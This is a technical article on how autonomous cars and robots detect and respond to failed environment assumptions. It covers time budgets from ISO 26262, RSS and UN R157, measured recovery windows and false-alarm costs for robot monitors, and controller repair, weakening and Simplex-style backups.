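### Time limits in standards and regulations

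Car makers already work with time limits of this kind. The table compares three of them.

| Time limit | Starts when | Ends when | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault-tolerant time interval (ISO 26262) | A fault occurs in the car | A hazardous event becomes possible | Engineers derive it for each hazard |
| Response time (responsibility-sensitive safety) | The distance to another car becomes unsafe | The car brakes | Engineers choose it |
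| Transition period (UN Regulation 157) | The car asks the driver to take over | The car may begin a minimal-risk manoeuvre | At least 10 s |

ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, defines the *fault-tolerant time interval* as the shortest time in which a fault could lead to a hazardous event if no safety mechanism intervened. This interval corresponds to t_harm. Within it, the car has to detect the fault and either reach a safe state or enter *emergency operation*, a temporary mode that keeps the car safe until it reaches one. For example, a car whose steering electronics fail could switch to a backup circuit within the interval and stop later. The standard covers malfunctions inside the car rather than the behaviour of other drivers, but engineers could allocate the time after a failed environment assumption in the same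 way.

*Responsibility-sensitive safety* (RSS) is a set of formal driving rules that researchers at the company Mobileye published in 2017. It includes the delay in the limit itself. A car that follows another must keep a distance of at least

vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/2b − v_f²/2B

Here v is the speed of the car behind and v_f that of the car in front. ρ is the response time, during which the car behind may accelerate at up to a. After that it brakes at b or more, while the car in front may brake at up to B. For a car approaching a stationary obstacle at 20 m/s, with a response time of 0.3 seconds and braking at 5 m/s², the distance is 46 m if the car doesn't accelerate during the response time, as in the lane-change budget. If it may accelerate at 2 m/s², the distance grows to 48.5 m. An alarm at exactly this distance still leaves time to react.

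RSS has a similar formula for sideways distances. It assumes that during the response time each car may accelerate towards the other at up to a chosen limit, and that both cars then brake sideways. This supplies the limit on sideways acceleration that the drift assumption lacked, but the calculation is only correct if the other driver reacts as well.

UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 157*, which covers automated lane keeping systems, sets a time for handing control to a person. UNECE is the United Nations commission that hosts negotiations on international vehicle rules. The UK Vehicle Certification Agency's *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles* describes these systems as performing the driving task instead of the driver on motorway-type roads. The regulation has been in force since January 2021, and the United Nations lists 57 parties to it. The amendments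 in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022), which took effect in January 2023, raised the maximum speed to 130 km/h and added lane changes.

When the system can't continue, it issues a *transition demand*, a request for the driver to take over. If the driver doesn't respond, the car waits at least 10 seconds after the demand before beginning a *minimal-risk manoeuvre*, normally a gentle stop. After a severe failure, the car may begin the manoeuvre immediately.

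For a planned event, such as the end of the motorway, the demand must come early enough for the car to stop before the event even if the driver never responds. At 20 m/s, the car travels 200 m in the 10 seconds and another 50 m while braking at 4 m/s², the usual maximum for this manoeuvre. At 130 km/h, the total is about 524 m. This exceeds the 300 m range of the LiDAR in Seshia's example, so the car would need to know about the event from a map or similar source.

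Ten seconds is far too long for a car that cuts in, so the regulation makes the system itself responsible for braking or swerving in an emergency. Its first version, which covered speeds up to 60 km/h, specified which cut-ins the system had to handle. It had to avoid a collision if the time to collision, at the moment the other car entered the lane, was more than

v_rel/(2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

where v_rel is the difference in speed. The other car's sideways movement also had to be visible for at least 0.72 seconds beforehand. The formula has the same structure as the lane-change budget, in which 46 m at 20 m/s is 20/(2 × 5) + 0.3 = 2.3 seconds. It includes 0.35 seconds of delay but assumes harder braking.

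Newer UN rules cover other levels of automation. Official Journal of the European Union's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) covers driver control assistance systems. The driver must supervise the car at all times when using these systems, so the driver's reaction remains part of the time budget. In June 2026, UNECE adopted the first global framework for automated driving systems, as Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports. The framework sets common safety requirements and a shared method for validating vehicles, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026).

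A matching regulation for vehicle approvals is not yet in force. In a notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave governments six months to object to the draft. The regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the parties object.

### How long drivers take to respond

The 2.5 seconds in the budget cover only a driver's reaction. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies and found that drivers took a little under 3 seconds on average to take control. They took over faster in urgent situations and more slowly if they were holding a phone or another device.

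The slowest drivers matter more to a time budget than the average driver. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) tested 26 drivers in a simulator without time pressure, and the drivers took from about 2 to 26 seconds to resume control. A transition period of 10 seconds would be enough for most of them but not all, so the car needs a manoeuvre it can perform without the driver. The slowest drivers would probably react sooner in an emergency, but they would also have less time to work out what to do.

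Designers can shorten the takeover. UNECE explains that Regulation 157 requires the car to switch off films and other entertainment on its own displays as soon as it issues a transition demand. This doesn't affect a driver who is looking at a phone or asleep. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends telling the person taking over what the hazard is, which actions are available and how much time remains, and measuring takeover times under a realistic workload. It assigns rapid physical hazards to automatic protection, because many collisions and losses of balance happen too fast for people to react. People are better suited to decisions that allow more time, such as how to resume work after a stop.

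### Measured windows for a robot arm

Physics gives a reasonable estimate of the last moment at which braking still helps a car, but for a robot arm that handles objects, researchers have to measure the last moment at which intervening still helps. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) measured it in simulation for two vision-language-action models, which are neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. Each attempt at a task was limited to 220 steps.

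They measured how long recovery remained possible by restarting the simulation:

1. Run the task normally and save the complete state of the simulator and the neural network every 8 or 10 steps.
2. Return to a saved state and let the robot continue. Repeat this several times with small random changes to the arm's movements.
3. From the same state, try a scripted recovery instead. The arm freezes, puts down and releases anything it appears to be holding, and moves back. Then the network takes over again.
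4. Count the state as *recoverable* if the estimated chance of success within the remaining steps is at least 50%.

The *recoverability horizon* is the latest recoverable state. The researchers estimated the chance of success cautiously, so that a few lucky restarts would not make a state count as recoverable. They ran 1,562 normal attempts, 262 of which failed, and 128,340 restarts.

The table shows the results for the 66 failures of one model, OpenVLA-OFT, on tasks with added disturbances.

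| Available response | Failures with a recoverable state | Median horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | 14 of 66 | step 44 |
| Scripted recovery | 33 of 66 | step 64 |
| Either | 34 of 66 | step 64 |

In the other 32 failures, neither response reached the 50% mark from any saved state, so even a perfect monitor could not have made these responses reliable.

The scripted recovery more than doubled the number of recoverable failures. In 13 failures that had a horizon under both responses, it moved the horizon later by a median of 40 steps. Improving the manoeuvre can therefore gain as much time as an earlier alarm. But the script takes 20 or 30 steps, and it didn't always help. With the second model, 25 of 55 failures were recoverable with or without the script, and the median horizon was step 70 with it and step 90 without it. In a test with more random disturbance, the script reduced the number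 of recoverable failures from 51 to 41 of 87.

Among failures with both an alarm and a horizon under "continue", every monitor raised more than half of its alarms after the horizon, too late for continuing to work. This is partly because the horizon comes so early. For OpenVLA-OFT, an alarm at a random moment would also have been late in about 73% of recoverable failures.

In the inequality, t_harm is a single deadline, but the chance of recovery doesn't always decline steadily. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues examined 20 failures more closely, and in 8 of them the scripted recovery's chance of success fell and later rose again. For such failures, responding immediately is not necessarily best.

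### What late and false alarms cost

Even an alarm that comes in time may not be worth acting on. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues calculated the burden of a simple response in which the robot stops at the alarm, someone resets the scene, and the robot starts again. They measured this burden in resets and weighted time so that a typical successful attempt counts as a tenth of a reset.

A caught failure saves the time the robot would have wasted until the 220-step limit. A false alarm interrupts an attempt that would have succeeded. The two balance at a false-alarm rate of

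f* = p/(1 − p) × d c (T_f − t_d) / (Δ + C)

with Δ = 1 + c (t_fa − T_s). Here

- p is the share of attempts that fail;
- d is the share of failures that trigger an alarm;
- c is the cost of one step;
- T_f is the length of a failed attempt, and t_d is the average step of a correct alarm;
- t_fa is the average step of a false alarm, and T_s is how long the interrupted attempts would otherwise have taken;
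- C is the average cost of completing the task if the robot never reacts to alarms.

One of the monitors raises an alarm when the gripper has barely moved for some time. With OpenVLA-OFT, 13.7% of attempts failed, and the monitor caught 87.9% of these failures, on average at step 133. Each caught failure saved 87 steps, or about 0.09 times the duration of a reset. Each false alarm added about 1.24 times the duration of a reset. This counts the reset and a new attempt, minus the time the interrupted attempt would still have taken. One false alarm therefore cancelled the time saved by about 14 caught failures.

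With these numbers, f* is 1.01%, but the monitor's false-alarm rate was 7.25%. Acting on its alarms made a completed task about 28% more expensive than ignoring them. Even a detector that recognized every failure at the first step would need a false-alarm rate no higher than 2.0 to 3.3%, depending on the model and on when the false alarms occur.

None of the tested monitors clearly reduced the cost in the two main settings. Replacing the reset with the scripted recovery made the extra cost 3 to 13 times smaller, but still gave no proven reduction overall. With alarm thresholds chosen to minimize cost, five of the eight combinations of monitor and response never raised an alarm in the final test. In one harder setting, where 34% of attempts failed, acting on a neural-network monitor's alarms reduced the cost slightly.

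Standard measures of detection accuracy and timing would not have shown this problem. The monitors passed 61 of 75 tests on those measures, but none of the 15 tests of whether using them was better than never intervening. One reason is that thresholds didn't carry over to new data. The neural-network monitor was set to a false-alarm rate of 5%, but its rate on new tasks was 26.5%.

Some of these monitors are neural networks that read the internal signals of the robot's own network, and others compare a simple score with a threshold fitted to data. None of them checks temporal-logic assumptions, but the monitor for a motionless gripper could be written as a deadline formula, "the gripper moves at least 1 cm at least once in every k checks", with k fitted to data. Like any monitor of a deadline, it can't raise the alarm until the deadline has passed, which helps explain why it was late.

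The break-even formula applies to any monitor because it uses only the rates and times of alarms. In this formula, an alarm is false if braking was unnecessary, but many such alarms from an assumption monitor would be correct that the assumption had failed.

The figures of 2.0 to 3.3% do not apply to a car. All 262 failures in the study were timeouts, so an early stop saved only time. If every caught failure also avoided damage equivalent to one reset, the break-even rate in the OpenVLA-OFT example would rise from 1% to about 11%, and the monitor would be worth using. But dangerous failures on the road are much rarer. If one attempt in 10,000 failed, a monitor with a 1% false-alarm rate would be worth using only if each caught failure avoided damage equivalent to about 120 resets. A crash could easily do more harm than 120 unnecessary stops, but an alarm would help only if it came in time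 to prevent the crash.

### Recovery on a real robot

Ajith, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) got better results in a test with real hardware. In *RoboMonitor*, they trained a neural network to watch a robot through cameras and report the current phase of its task, whether something has gone wrong and whether the task is complete. If something has gone wrong, a separate program starts a predefined recovery.

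In 40 trials, a two-armed robot had to pick up reels, pass them from one arm to the other and put them into a box. The monitor detected 15 of the 18 failures, and 13 of the 15 recoveries succeeded. The robot completed 35 of the 40 trials. In a simulated sorting task, the monitor detected 11 of 12 failures, all 11 recoveries succeeded, and the robot completed 39 of 40 trials.

There were no false alarms in the 80 trials, but with so few trials the true rate could still be as high as 3.7% per trial, which is more than was tolerable for the ideal detector in the RESCUE experiments. The comparison is only rough, because this robot responds with a targeted recovery, which may carry a much smaller penalty than a reset.

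The monitor takes 180 to 200 milliseconds to evaluate each set of eight observations. The full response takes longer because some of those observations have to show the failure before the monitor can detect it, and Ajith and colleagues do not report the delay from a failure to its alarm. That delay matters little in this task, since a reel that has fallen onto the table will probably still be there a few seconds later. But in the lane-change budget, 200 milliseconds would take up two thirds of the 0.3 seconds before braking.

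### A deadline for every assumption

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* proposes that engineers specify a deadline for every condition they monitor, along with the signal, the alarm threshold, the response and who is responsible for it. For the lane change, such an entry could look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Assumption | Cars within 46 m drift sideways at less than 0.23 m/s |
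| Signal and update rate | Lateral position from the LiDAR, every 5 ms |
| Alarm threshold | 0.23 m/s minus the possible measurement error |
| Response and deadline | Full braking, no later than 0.3 s after the violation |
| Responsible | The car, without confirmation from the driver |

The deadline also limits how long the monitor can go without data. According to the survey, monitors can also fail, for example because their information is out of date. If a truck blocks the LiDAR's view of car B for half a second, the sampling delay grows from 0.005 to 0.5 seconds. The stopping distance increases to about 56 m and the drift limit falls to 0.21 m/s. If the car was relying on the limit of 0.23 m/s, it has to start slowing down before car B reappears.

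## What the system does after an assumption fails

The time budget is calculated for one manoeuvre of known length, but engineers can choose among several responses, which preserve more or less of the original guarantee.

Bloem and colleagues set out four goals for a synthesized system. "Be Correct" means keeping the guarantees whenever the assumptions hold. "Don't be Lazy" means keeping them as well as possible even when the assumptions fail. "Never Give Up" means still trying to keep them when the environment could force a violation but might not. "Cooperate" means helping the environment keep its assumptions. Standard synthesis meets only the first goal, and each alternative they survey misses at least one.

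| Response | What survives | Prepared in advance | What can be proved | Time after the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tolerate the violation | Every guarantee, without a pause | A controller built to absorb violations | All guarantees, up to a set number of violations | None |
| Repair the plan | Every guarantee, after a pause | The specification, a set of skills and a safe way to wait | All guarantees under a looser assumption, once a repair exists | About 12 seconds to minutes |
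| Accept a weaker guarantee | Part of the specification | A controller for each weaker version | The weaker version | One control step |
| Switch to a backup | Safety, but not the task | A backup controller and the states it can handle | A safety property, if the model is right | One control step, then the manoeuvre |
| Hand over to a person | Whatever the person manages | Enough warning time | Nothing about the outcome | Seconds |

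### Tolerating the violation

The simplest way to tolerate violations of an assumption is to delete it before synthesizing the controller. Bloem and colleagues expect this to work only rarely, because engineers usually add an assumption when they can't do without it. But a controller that needs an assumption in general may still tolerate a few violations of it.

Ehlers and Topcu (2014) developed a method for synthesizing *k-resilient* controllers, which Bloem and colleagues summarize. A k-resilient controller keeps its guarantees as long as no more than k violations of the safety assumptions occur between two periods without violations, and each of these periods is long enough for it to recover. If tolerating more violations of one assumption means tolerating fewer of another, the method finds every combination in which no tolerance can be raised without lowering another.

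Suppose a robot arm takes parcels off a belt. The arm can clear two parcels per step, and a tray holds up to four waiting parcels. The guarantee is that the tray never overflows, and the assumption is that at most one parcel arrives per step, though the belt can deliver four. Each violation adds at most two parcels to the tray, and each quiet step, when the assumption holds, removes at least one if any are waiting. The arm can therefore handle two violations if four quiet steps follow.

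A controller that cleared only one parcel per step would also be correct under the original assumption. But a step with four arrivals would leave three parcels on the tray, and if one parcel then arrived at every step, the tray would never empty. A second step with four arrivals would make it overflow. The synthesis algorithm therefore has to account for possible violations in advance. Bloem and colleagues describe another method that adds recovery moves to a finished controller. It takes less planning, but the controller's normal behaviour isn't designed to allow for violations.

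Tolerance also changes when the monitor should raise the alarm. For the arm, a single crowded step requires no action, so the monitor can count violations and quiet steps and raise the alarm only when the tolerance is used up.

### Repairing the plan during operation

Some violations make the task impossible with the current plan. If someone leaves a traffic cone on the only route that a robot knows, no amount of tolerance will get it to its destination. Meng and Kress-Gazit (2024), in *Automated Robot Recovery from Assumption Violations of High-Level Specifications*, let the robot extend its abilities:

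1. A monitor checks every change in the environment against the safety assumptions.
2. If an assumption fails, the robot stops what it is doing, and the program loosens the assumption to permit the change it has just observed.
3. The program synthesizes a new controller that starts from the present state and resumes the interrupted goal first.
4. If no such controller exists, the program changes the start and end conditions of existing skills at random until it finds new skills that make the specification realizable.
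5. A motion planner turns the new skills into movements. If it can't, the program looks for others.

They demonstrated the method on a Hello Robot Stretch, a wheeled robot with one arm. The robot carried a cup between a loading table and an assembly table. The times below include loosening the assumption, searching for skills and synthesizing the controller.

| Violation | New skills | Time |
|---|---|---|
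| A stone appears where the robot meant to put down a block | Put the block on another table | 17.5 s |
| The cup becomes empty on the way to the assembly table | Turn back to the loading area | 12.5 s |
| A cone appears on the route | Drive around it | 98.1 s |

These are single runs. Another search for the second repair took 38 seconds instead of 10.7, though it found a simpler solution. Detection was easier than it would be outside a laboratory, because a motion-capture system tracked the objects and a person used a keyboard to enter the state of the cup.

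For obstacles, the loosened assumption permits only the exact change that occurred, and only when all other objects are where they were at that moment. If someone moves the same obstacle in the same way while the cup is somewhere else, the monitor will raise another alarm.

The random search becomes impractical as the number of variables grows. *INPROVF* (Meng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) replaces it with a language model, OpenAI's o1-preview. The model receives a description of the robot, its task and the violation, and proposes new skills. A synthesis tool then checks whether the specification is realizable with them. If it isn't, the program identifies the safety rule or goal causing the problem and prompts the model again, up to five times. The check rejects bad proposals, though each one delays the response.

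Meng and colleagues tested 12 violations in four simulated settings, three times each, and 35 of the 36 runs (97.22%) produced a valid repair. Without the feedback, the success rate fell to 72.22%. In the factory setting from the 2024 demonstration, which had 37 variables, the new method took 92 seconds on average and the old one took 144. In the three larger settings, with 64 to 79 variables, the old method never finished within the 3,000-second limit. When they removed the limit in one case, the computer ran out of memory after more than five hours.

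Neither method is fast enough for a hazard on the road. Even the quickest repair takes 12.5 seconds, almost three times the total time available for automatic braking in the lane-change example. The robots can tolerate this delay because they stop before computing the repair, but the proof covers only the repaired controller, not the wait. Meng and Kress-Gazit acknowledge that if an obstacle enters the aisle where the robot already is, the safety rule is broken at once and no new skill can undo that.

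### Accepting a weaker guarantee

Designers can decide in advance which guarantees a system should give up if it can't keep them all. Suppose a system must answer two clients immediately but can answer only one at a time, and its designers assume the clients never ask together. When they do, Bloem and colleagues would like the system to ignore one request and then carry on normally.

*Robust synthesis* makes this preference precise by measuring how badly the assumptions and the guarantees fail, for instance by counting the steps at which a safety property is violated. The algorithm then searches for a controller that keeps violations of the guarantees small in proportion to violations of the assumptions. Counting steps doesn't work for liveness properties, so one approach requires that if the safety assumptions fail at only finitely many steps, the safety guarantees do too. Any violation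 could be the last, so the system has to attempt recovery after each one.

An engineer can also prepare a separate controller for each weaker specification, so that switching takes a single control step. But the new controller must be able to satisfy its specification from the state the system is in when the alarm goes off. For example, a guarantee to stay at least 50 m behind the car ahead is useless as a fallback if the gap is already 30 m.

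After a trace violates an assumption, Georgescu and colleagues search for a new specification that permits the trace, is realizable, and weakens the original as little as possible. Their method can weaken a formula by narrowing the condition under which it applies, adding an alternative outcome, or replacing "now" with "eventually".

Georgescu and colleagues compared their method with deleting the broken assumptions and then as many guarantees as necessary. On five standard examples, including a lift, a mine pump and traffic lights, their method preserved every original guarantee, while deletion lost some in three of the five. However, their method searched more than 4,500 specifications to find one for the mine pump. They recommend it where there is no hard time limit, so it is suited to preparing the next software update rather than responding within seconds.

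When two specifications give the same guarantees, some researchers prefer the one with the stronger assumption. They worry that an assumption weakened too far can stop matching the real environment, and that the system may then give up guarantees needlessly when it adapts again. Seshia instead wants the weakest assumption.

One of the possible repairs that Georgescu and colleagues mention for the bus arbiter is defective. It replaces the assumption "the lock never comes on" with "the lock is on only while neither component has a grant". They say this keeps the specification realizable with all its guarantees. But the new assumption is logically equivalent to one of those guarantees, that the arbiter grants nothing while the lock is on. It doesn't limit how long the lock lasts, so the environment can still block every request forever. The arbiter can end the blocking only by granting access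 during a lock, which violates both the assumption and its own guarantee in the same step. A tool that accepts this repair must be treating the arbiter's fault as a failure of the environment.

### Switching to a backup controller

In *runtime assurance*, also known as the Simplex architecture, a capable but unverified controller drives the system, and a simpler verified one takes over when safety is at risk. *Monitor-Based Runtime Assurance for Temporal Logic Specifications* (Abate, Feron and Coogan, 2019) extends this pattern to any safety property in linear temporal logic (LTL). It leaves out liveness because guaranteeing it would amount to synthesizing a complete controller.

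Their design has a *performance controller*, a *backup controller* and a mechanism that chooses between them. The backup has a *high-assurance region*, the set of states from which it can keep the property true forever. A state here includes the monitor's state as well as the machine's, because whether the next move is safe may depend on what happened earlier.

The performance controller may leave this region, but only if it can show a way back. At each step, the mechanism does the following:

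1. It asks the performance controller for a sequence of future inputs.
2. It simulates the machine and the monitor under these inputs, up to a maximum number of steps.
3. If the simulation reaches the high-assurance region without violating the property, the machine carries out the first input, and the mechanism stores the rest.
4. If the simulation fails, the machine carries out the sequence stored at the previous step, and then the backup takes over for good.

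For example, a delivery robot might work in a narrow corridor with bays at cells 0 and 4. It must not block the corridor for more than six steps in a row. It can stand still in a bay forever, so the bays are its high-assurance region.

| Step | Cell | Proposed inputs | Result of simulation | Robot's move | Left in store |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 (bay) | Forward four times | Reaches the bay | Forward | Forward three times |
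| 2 | 1 | Forward three times | Reaches the bay | Forward | Forward twice |
| 3 | 2 | Stand still | Blocks the corridor too long | Forward, from the store | Forward once |
| 4 | 3 | Not needed | – | Forward, from the store | Nothing |
| 5 | 4 (bay) | Not needed | – | Stay | – |

The safety argument is by induction. A robot that starts in a bay starts safe. Afterwards it always has either a newly verified way back or the rest of the last one, which is still valid because the robot is exactly where the simulation predicted. Real machines drift from their predictions, so Abate and colleagues also treat systems with a disturbance. They need a bound on the size of the disturbance, but they don't need to know how likely each disturbance is.

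An ordinary monitor for the same property would raise the alarm too late, whereas the recovery check fails while the robot can still recover. The check requires more computation, since it may have to simulate dozens of future steps within a single control step. Engineers can reduce this computation by building a better backup. If the backup could drive the robot to a bay from any cell, for example, almost the whole corridor would be in the high-assurance region, but someone would have to verify that backup beforehand.

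In the published algorithm, the backup keeps control forever, but it could safely hand control back. Once the robot is in a bay, the performance controller can propose a new sequence, and if the simulation accepts it, the same induction applies. An engineer might still require several good proposals in a row before handing control back, so that a faulty controller doesn't keep leaving the bay and returning.

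### Safe driving and failed missions

A backup that keeps a car from crashing may not help it complete its mission. In *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, Tsai and Hariri (2026) gave simulated cars missions with required checkpoints, forbidden zones and limited fuel, then injected faults into the planner's commands, such as skipping a checkpoint. Their monitor simulates each command several steps ahead and rejects it if the car would become unsafe or could no longer finish its mission. After a rejection, a fallback controller keeps the car in its lane and slows it down.

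They ran 108 simulations with each method:

| Method | Missions completed | Runs with detected mission faults | Fallbacks per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| No runtime assurance | 44% | 0% | 0 |
| Simplex, driving safety only | 44% | 0% | 1.4 |
| Mission monitor without prediction | 44% | 41% | 30.3 |
| Mission monitor with prediction | 73% | 59% | 5.4 |

The third row shows why lead time matters. That monitor checked mission rules and detected many faults, but the cars completed no more missions than they did without a monitor, because it often intervened too late for the mission to succeed. Looking ahead took only 0.08 milliseconds per step.

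Even with prediction, about a quarter of the missions failed. Also, the faults were in the planner rather than the environment, so the simulator's predictions of the road remained valid. If an environment assumption had failed, the monitor might have based its predictions on a wrong model.

### Handing over to a person and taking control back

The proof does not cover what happens after a person takes over, for example when the 2014 human-in-the-loop algorithm calls for one. Abate and colleagues give a human operator as an example of a performance controller, because nobody can verify in advance what a person will do.

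The recovery check could in principle continue during manual control and override a dangerous command. This makes sense if the person took over for convenience. But if they took over because an assumption failed, the check may rest on that same assumption, and the person may be right to ignore it.

A person can also help without steering the robot. Meng and Kress-Gazit describe an earlier method by Wong and colleagues that asks the user for a new assumption when it can't find a plan. If an obstacle blocks an aisle, the user might add the assumption that the aisle will always clear eventually, and the robot then waits. The user can draw on facts the robot has no information about, such as that the obstacle is a cleaner's trolley.

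Before the system takes back control from a person, the assumption should hold again, and the controller must be able to keep its guarantee from the current state. A synthesis tool can check the second condition because it computes the set of states from which this is possible. If the original controller was not designed to start from the state in which the person left the machine, the program can synthesize a new controller for that state, as Meng and Kress-Gazit do after a violation.

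The conditions for the system to take back control should also be stricter than those for giving it up. Suppose a car calls its driver when a neighbouring car drifts faster than 0.15 m/s. If the system took over again as soon as the drift slowed to 0.14 m/s, control could switch back and forth every few seconds when a neighbouring car weaves slightly. Waiting until every nearby car's drift has stayed below 0.1 m/s for ten seconds would prevent that.

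### When the same event disables the backup

All these responses have assumptions of their own, and the event that triggers the alarm may break those too. For example, a driver in heavy rain swerves around a puddle and exceeds the drift limit the autonomous car relies on. The autonomous car responds by braking, but on the wet road it can decelerate at only 3 m/s² instead of the assumed 5 m/s². With the same delay of 0.3 seconds, it needs 73 m to stop instead of 46 m.

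A shared cause of failure undermines the usual argument for having a backup. Suppose the main assumption fails once in 1,000 hours, and the backup fails in one of every 100 tests. If the failures are independent, both occur together once in 100,000 hours. But if rain causes half of the assumption's failures and also disables the backup, both fail together at least once in 2,000 hours, and testing the backup on dry roads would not reveal this.

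An early simulation study, *Towards the Verification of Safety-critical Autonomous Systems in Dynamic Environments* (Aniculaesei, Howar and colleagues, 2016), shows the strengths and limits of a simple backup. The researchers used a model checker to prove that a service robot never collides with anything while the robot is moving, assuming that no obstacle moves faster than 0.2 m/s. During operation, a monitor watches an area in front of the robot, and the robot brakes to a standstill if an obstacle there exceeds that speed.

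Aniculaesei and colleagues varied the obstacle's top speed and the radius of the monitored area. The robot avoided collisions in more environments than the assumption covered, including some with obstacles faster than 0.2 m/s. Collisions still occurred if the radius was too small, even when the obstacle kept to that speed limit. They also occurred with a larger radius if the obstacle was too fast.

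Their formula for the distance at which the robot must brake explains this result:

robot's speed × braking time + obstacle's speed × braking time + buffer

Suppose the robot moves at 0.5 m/s and takes 2 seconds to stop, and ignore the buffer. An obstacle at 0.2 m/s then requires 1.4 m. If the monitored area extends to 2 m, the robot has 0.6 m to spare, and braking is safe for obstacles of up to 0.5 m/s. The formula overestimates the distance needed because it assumes the robot keeps its full speed while braking, but an obstacle at 1 m/s would still reach the robot after about 1.5 seconds, before it has stopped. The backup therefore depends on a limit on the obstacle's speed, as the original proof did, but the limit is higher.

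That higher limit is the best reply to the objection. A backup can rely on assumptions, but they should be weaker than the main controller's and fail later by at least the response time. An obstacle that speeds up gradually passes 0.2 m/s well before it reaches 0.5 m/s, so the robot can stop before the higher limit is broken. An obstacle that suddenly accelerates from 0.1 to 1 m/s breaks both limits almost at once.

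The system can also monitor the backup's assumption before it needs the backup. If the car detects a wet road, it should slow down immediately, even though every other driver is behaving perfectly. The recovery check of Abate and colleagues applies the same principle by confirming at every step that a way back exists. But the check depends on an accurate model. If someone has left a trolley in front of the bay and the model doesn't include it, the check will accept a route that leads into the trolley.

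Keeping the way back short helps because the delivery robot depends on a clear corridor only until it reaches the next bay. With more bays or a smaller maximum number of simulated steps, it would depend on the corridor for less time, though a smaller maximum would also rule out some useful routes.

None of this protects against an event that breaks the main assumption and the backup's assumption in the same step. Engineers can add a second backup with still weaker assumptions, but they can't continue indefinitely, and the last response will be something like full braking with no proof that it is enough. Full braking may still be right, because hitting an obstacle at 5 m/s is much less dangerous than hitting it at 20 m/s. But the safety case should list it as an attempt to reduce harm, separately from the verified manoeuvres.
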